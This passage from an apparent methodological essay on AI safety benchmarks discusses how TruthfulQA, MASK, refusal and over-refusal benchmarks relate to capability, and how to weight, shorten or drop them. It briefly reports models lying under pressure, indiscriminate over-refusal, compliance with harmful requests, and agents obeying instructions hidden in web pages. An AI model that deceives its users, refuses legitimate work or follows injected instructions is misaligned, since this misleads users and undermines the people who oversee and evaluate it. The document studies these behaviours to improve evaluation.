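Random noise is a less likely explanation. When the team collected answers again, the verdicts on about 25% of items changed, but if these changes are independent, they mostly cancel out over 817 items. They give a model's total score a standard error of √(0.125/817), or about 1.2 percentage points.

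Noise doesn't explain Federiakin's result either. TruthfulQA scores in that sample had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. With the 684 questions Federiakin describes, sampling error would be at most 1.9 points, or about 4% of the variance. Nearly all of the unexplained 57.5% must come from stable differences between models.

#### Choice of models

Ren and colleagues' result and Federiakin's conflict less than they seem to. With 26 models, the 95% interval around Ren and colleagues' correlation of 0.81 runs from 0.62 to 0.91, which includes Federiakin's 0.65. A correlation of 0.81 also leaves 34% of the variance unexplained, which one study emphasised while the other emphasised the explained 66%.

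The remaining gap could come from mixing base and chat models, which Ren and colleagues analysed separately but the leaderboard combined. Suppose that within each type, TruthfulQA scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and correlate with capability at 0.8, and that chat training raises scores by 10 points without changing capability. If half the models are chat models, the overall correlation falls to 0.8 × 8/√(64 + 25), or 0.68, which is close to what Federiakin found.

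Desai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their 53 models had all been trained to follow instructions, and their version of TruthfulQA was multiple-choice. They grouped it with three knowledge benchmarks. Within that group, one shared trait was almost enough, since giving each benchmark in a pair its own trait raised AUC by only 0.002 on average.

The best test would be to repeat Federiakin's analysis separately for base and chat models. If TruthfulQA's loading rises to about 0.8 in both groups, much of its distinct variance reflects chat training. That would still be a real difference between models, perhaps one relevant to safety, but an evaluator comparing only chat models would learn less from TruthfulQA.

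A large share of unexplained variance also isn't enough to show that a benchmark measures truthfulness. On the same leaderboard, the general factor left 45% of the variance unexplained in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Federiakin found that the unexplained parts of TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, correlated at −0.56, and suggested that vague common sense may conflict with factual accuracy. Differences in how developers trained the models could also explain the correlation.

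The separate factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found is consistent with the capability result. Their suite had no capability benchmarks, so TruthfulQA could be unrelated to refusal and still correlate strongly with capability. Adding a capability score for the same 134 models would test this. Running the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA on them would show how much the format and scorer contribute to the separate factor.

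### MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from ability

TruthfulQA can't separate honesty from knowledge because a model may give a false answer that it believes. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues called for honesty benchmarks that avoid this problem, and several of them then helped build one, described in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It measures honesty separately from accuracy, which it defines as the correctness of a model's beliefs.

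The benchmark first asks a question without pressure to find out what the model believes. It then puts the model in a situation that encourages lying and checks whether the answer contradicts that belief. For a question about the capital of Australia, the possible results are:

| Belief without pressure | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
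| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No |

A benchmark that only checks whether the final answer is true would pass a model that lies and happens to be right (the last row) and fail a model that is honest but wrong (the third row).

MASK has more than 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure used in the benchmark. In some examples, the model privately receives facts and encouragement to tell the user something else. In others, it is asked to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or defend a false statement it has already made.

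Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. Most leading models scored well on older truthfulness benchmarks yet often lied under pressure. The benchmark's design therefore seems to have removed much of the influence that model ability has on TruthfulQA scores.

That isn't enough to show that MASK adds information to a suite of safety benchmarks. One of its six categories asks models to produce disinformation, and refusal benchmarks contain similar requests. A model can avoid contradicting its beliefs by declining to answer, so if MASK doesn't count a refusal as a lie, a model that refuses often will appear honest. MASK scores could then correlate closely with scores on refusal benchmarks, even if they are unrelated to capability. Desai and colleagues, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Ai2 all left MASK out of their comparisons, so their results can't show whether this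 happens.

An author could run MASK on the models that Desai and colleagues tested, predict its scores from capability and refusal, and check whether the part of the scores left unexplained is repeatable. An experiment on individual models would be more convincing. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, can make models more honest. If such a change raised a model's honesty score without changing its accuracy or refusal rate, neither knowledge nor caution could explain the improvement.

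## Deciding whether to add, merge or drop the benchmark

An evaluator might still want to run MASK even if capability and refusal predicted its scores perfectly. Correlations across models show whether a benchmark separates a particular set of models in a new way, but decisions about releasing a model often depend on other things, such as whether that model ever fails in a way that matters.

### When all models get the same result

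If every model gets the same score on a benchmark, its correlation with any other benchmark is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Dropping items that every model passes or fails, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, makes sense for comparing models. But scores would also be identical if every model gave working instructions for a nerve agent, and that result would be alarming.

Correlation also doesn't show whether models meet a fixed threshold, because it ignores the level of the scores. Suppose a developer won't release a model that complies with more than 5% of harmful requests. Four models comply with 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of the requests in an existing benchmark, and with 11%, 12%, 13% and 14% in a new one with more realistic wording. The two sets of scores have a correlation of exactly 1, but all four models are under the 5% limit on the existing benchmark and over it on the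 new one.

Rare failures are easy to miss. A model that fails on 0.6% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing all 500 items in a set of independent items (0.994⁵⁰⁰), so a perfect score can't rule out that failure rate.

Yu and colleagues illustrate why a rate this small can matter. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright items. To estimate the yearly cost to a medium-sized platform, they multiply this rate by the share of queries that look like jailbreaks (1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. The calculation counts every jailbreak attempt as a copyright request, so the estimate is probably too high, and they present it only as a rough illustration. Their estimate for a platform with a million daily users is at least a hundred times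 larger.

A threshold for release should also take account of how common each type of request is. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often such requests appear in WildChat. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of AIR 2024's self-harm requests and 95.1% of its hateful ones, which look like similar results. After the adjustment, the estimates are 1.1 and 6.9 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries. (Their published estimates for violence and sexual content seem to use each other's prevalence, so readers should recalculate those two.)

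### Constructs made of separate parts

Some useful measures combine things that have no particular reason to correlate. The Apgar score, a quick check of a newborn's condition, adds up scores of 0, 1 or 2 for skin colour, heart rate, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing (*Health indices for the evaluation and monitoring of health in children*). Desai and colleagues' item-level test assumes that a benchmark measures one trait, and they mention the Apgar score as an exception to that assumption.

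Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, distinguish reflective from formative measures. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the answers. Melancholia causes both tiredness and low mood, so questions about them should correlate, and dropping one question does little harm. In a formative measure, the parts make up the construct. Job loss, divorce and a death in the family all add to life stress, but they may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. Dropping one can change what the total means.

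"Agent safety" may be a formative construct, meaning one defined by its components, which need not correlate. An agent that refuses harmful tasks but obeys instructions hidden in a web page is unsafe, and so is one that ignores the hidden instructions but carries out harmful tasks. If so, the weak correlations among agent safety benchmarks are no reason to drop any of them.

It isn't always clear which description fits. In newborns with drug withdrawal, the withdrawal causes the symptoms, which suggests a reflective measure. But the symptoms vary so much between infants that they correlate poorly with each other, and *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* concludes that the existing tools don't fit the reflective model.

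This argument is also easy to abuse, since anyone with a noisy benchmark could claim that it measures a separate part of safety. Authors who make this argument should name that part in advance and show that the benchmark measures it reliably. If an evaluator would refuse to release a model that failed only this benchmark, the benchmark is worth keeping even if other benchmarks predict how today's models score on it.

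### Changing one property of a single model

Interventions provide a second kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on how the sampled models happen to differ. If changing one property of a model changes its score on the new safety benchmark but not its ability scores, the benchmark must be sensitive to something besides ability.

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) did this by prompting five models to answer like someone with a particular personality, using lists of adjectives such as "extremely careless". Each list described a high, medium or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits. They then ran ability and safety benchmarks, including ETHICS, which had a capability correlation of 0.82 across chat models in 2024. The table shows accuracy with no personality prompt and with the low-agreeableness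 prompt.

| Model | ETHICS, commonsense morality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4% → 41.3% | 84.6% → 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.5% → 39.5% | 89.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% → 38.4% | 77.8% → 73.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.9% → 44.7% | 89.0% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.0% → 43.0% | 63.5% → 52.6% |

GPT-4.1's ethics score fell by 30 points, while its MMLU score fell by less than one. A benchmark score can therefore correlate closely with capability across models and still change for other reasons within one model. Llama 3 8B is weaker evidence for this because its MMLU score fell by 11 points.

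Prompting for low conscientiousness gave a much less useful result. GPT-4.1's commonsense score fell to 38.7%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 84.6% to 67.8%. A model playing a careless person may answer everything carelessly. Fitz and colleagues write that this prompt lowered three models' scores on safety tasks by 20 to 40 points, but in their tables Llama 4 Maverick loses at most about 12 points.

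#### What the personality prompts can establish

Fitz and colleagues argue that their results challenge the case against safety benchmarks that correlate with capability. The results do show that the commonsense score isn't purely a measure of ability, but score differences between released models, which haven't been told to be disagreeable, could still come entirely from differences in ability.

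It is also unclear which property the prompt changed. The low-agreeableness prompt uses opposites of the high-agreeableness adjectives, which include "moral" and "honest", so it is more or less an instruction to give immoral answers. On the commonsense items, which have two possible answers, all five models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They could probably still identify many of the right answers and avoided them. If so, the benchmark detected role-play, which may have little to do with how the models behave by default.

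The effect was also uneven within ETHICS. GPT-4.1 lost 19 points on utilitarianism but less than 2 on each of deontology, justice and virtue.

When Fitz and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be neither agreeable nor disagreeable, even this neutral prompt lowered its commonsense score by 6.7 points. A fall of 30 points is clearly larger, but a change of 5 points would have meant little. They acknowledge that the study relies on a single style of prompt and does not fully control for capability. They varied the tone, word order and randomness settings only for conscientiousness.

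A claim of novelty must be supported by a comparison with existing safety benchmarks as well as ability tests. Suppose researchers train a model to admit uncertainty. If its score rises by 15 points on a new honesty benchmark and by 14 and 16 on two older ones, the new benchmark probably measures the same thing. If the older scores don't change, the new benchmark responds to something the older ones miss. Testing several interventions on several models would make the result much more convincing, as would adding a control intervention that shouldn't affect honesty.

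### Why a useful benchmark can make an average worse

Regression can show that a benchmark improves prediction, but only when each benchmark gets the best possible weight. In practice, evaluators often take a simple average. Suppose an existing benchmark correlates with an outcome at 0.6, a new one correlates with it at 0.2, and the two correlate with each other at 0.1. With optimal weights, the correlation between the combined score and the outcome is

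√((0.6² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.1²)) = 0.62.

This is slightly better than the 0.60 from the old benchmark alone. If we standardise both scores and give them equal weights, the correlation is

(0.6 + 0.2)/√(2 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.54.

The new benchmark has incremental validity, but adding it to an equally weighted average makes the prediction worse. The optimal weights are about 0.59 for the old benchmark and 0.14 for the new one, so equal weighting gives the new one far too much influence. In this example, the equally weighted average would predict better than the old benchmark alone only if the new benchmark's correlation with the outcome were above 0.29.

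*Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) found that in some personnel selection settings, weighting two predictors equally eliminates the gain from the second or makes the combination worse than the first alone. The same can happen with multiple hurdles, where candidates have to pass each test in turn.

Averaging scores also gives extra weight to anything that several benchmarks measure. Suppose a suite contains one refusal benchmark and one over-refusal benchmark. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 50, and a more balanced model scores 60 on both. If we add a second refusal benchmark that gives the same scores as the first, the indiscriminate model's average rises to 67 while the balanced model's stays at 60. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn about this extra weight and about the average hiding the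 trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. They recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

For formative constructs, a total can hide a serious failure. On the Apgar score, a newborn could in principle get 0 for breathing and 2 for each of the other four signs, and the total of 8 would count as reassuring. Avila and colleagues call this a cancellation effect and suggest that weighted scores usually suit formative measures better. Equal weights can still be reasonable, though. According to *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, the five Apgar signs aren't equally important, but Virginia Apgar left them unweighted because she wanted staff to be able to calculate the score easily while caring for the infant.

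AI evaluators rarely face that kind of time pressure. If they have a good outcome measure and enough models, they can estimate weights from data. Otherwise, it seems best to report the scores separately and set a minimum score for any behaviour where failure would be unacceptable on its own. These minimums may predict an average outcome less well, but they stop a high score on one benchmark from offsetting a dangerous failure on another.

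### Cost and shortened tests

Desai and colleagues used 1,050 hours of computing, or about 19 hours per benchmark for the whole set of models. This is modest, but it excludes long agent tasks and human grading, which can cost far more. If a benchmark is expensive and adds little, it makes sense to ask whether fewer items would be enough.

In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' adaptive tests, each new item is the one that should be most informative at the model's current estimated trait level. An item's information is

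*a*²*P*(1 − *P*),

where *a* is its discrimination and *P* is the model's estimated chance of passing. An item with a 50% chance provides about five times as much information as an equally discriminating item with a 95% chance (0.25*a*² compared with 0.0475*a*²).

Besides reproducing the rankings, about ten adaptively chosen items gave good estimates of the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmarks. The errors were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. This advantage shrank as tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run 50 items may therefore not need adaptive selection.

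The team needed answers to the full benchmarks from three-quarters of their models before they could choose the items. So anyone introducing a new benchmark would have to run it in full on many models before shortening it for later ones.

A shortened test also can't measure more than the full benchmark, because its items are chosen for how well they reproduce the full benchmark's results. If HarmBench doesn't predict fraud in real use, ten of its items won't either. A shortened test may even measure less. Ten items can't provide separate scores for SORRY-Bench's 44 topics, and an item that every current model passes doesn't help reproduce differences in the results, so the method may leave it out even if a future failure on it would be serious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that the chosen items may not stay informative for future models.

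Shortening a benchmark makes its cost a weaker reason to drop it. An evaluator could run ten items during development, for example to see whether further training has changed a model's refusals, and save the full set for release decisions.

### Reasons to keep a redundant benchmark

Some redundancy between benchmarks is useful. If a second team writes its own items and gets the same model ranking, that ranking is less likely to depend on one team's wording. Rewording prompts can change a ranking, as when Kimi K2 fell from second place to seventh on the rewritten AIR 2024 prompts.

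A redundant benchmark can also help detect leaked items, because its scores closely predict scores on the older benchmark. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of safety benchmarks use fixed data, and developers may train models on published items, deliberately or not. Suppose an old benchmark and a new, unpublished one correlate at 0.95, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Predicting the old score from the new one then typically gives an error of about 3 points, so a model that scores 15 points above its prediction on the old benchmark may well have seen the items. If the benchmarks correlated at only 0.5, the typical error would be about 9 points, and a 15-point gap would not be unusual.

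Covering another language is also a good reason to add a benchmark. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that don't use Latin characters, so their data can't show whether a refusal benchmark in Thai or Amharic would rank models the way the English ones do. Even if the rankings matched, a developer would still need to know whether a model was safe enough in that language. Short tests could make such checks practical, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that they must be calibrated and validated for each new setting.

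### Matching the decision to the results

The table lists common patterns of results. If more than one row fits, the highest one applies. "Merge" means combining the items of two benchmarks into one score.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nearly all models pass, or nearly all fail | Add as a pass-or-fail check if a failure would affect release; otherwise drop |
| Rankings change when the author repeats the measurement | Drop until more items or a better scorer make it reliable |
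| It measures an essential part of a construct that no other benchmark covers | Add as a separate score, whatever its correlations |
| It ranks models differently only because of its scorer | Use the scorer as a replacement on the old prompts if people find it more accurate; drop the new prompts |
| It ranks models like an existing benchmark but is cheaper or has unleaked items | Use as a replacement |
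| It ranks models like an existing benchmark at a similar cost, and both are noisy | Merge |
| It ranks models like an existing benchmark, costs more and covers no new language | Drop |
| Capability and existing safety scores predict all its repeatable variation | Drop from comparisons of models; keep for testing training methods if interventions move it separately |
| It has repeatable variation that other scores miss, and it improves prediction of an outcome | Add, with a suitable weight in forecasts of that outcome |
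| It has repeatable variation that other scores miss, but nobody has tested it against an outcome | Add as a separate score and leave it out of averages |

These decisions apply to a particular set of models, so evaluators should review them when new models behave differently. To let others check the decision, a benchmark paper should report:

- the claim of novelty and the result that would refute it, both fixed before the author sees the scores;
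- the models, with their families, versions and access dates, and the exact prompts and scorer;
- every model's answer to every item, or a way for researchers to request them if publication would leak the items;
- the benchmark's reliability, and how many models scored at the floor or ceiling;
- correlations with capability and with the closest safety benchmarks, before and after correction for noise, with intervals that allow for related models;
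- the results of swapping scorers, and how much of the unexplained variation is repeatable;
- any gain in predicting an outside outcome, with the weights used;
- the risks, languages and types of use that the benchmark doesn't cover.
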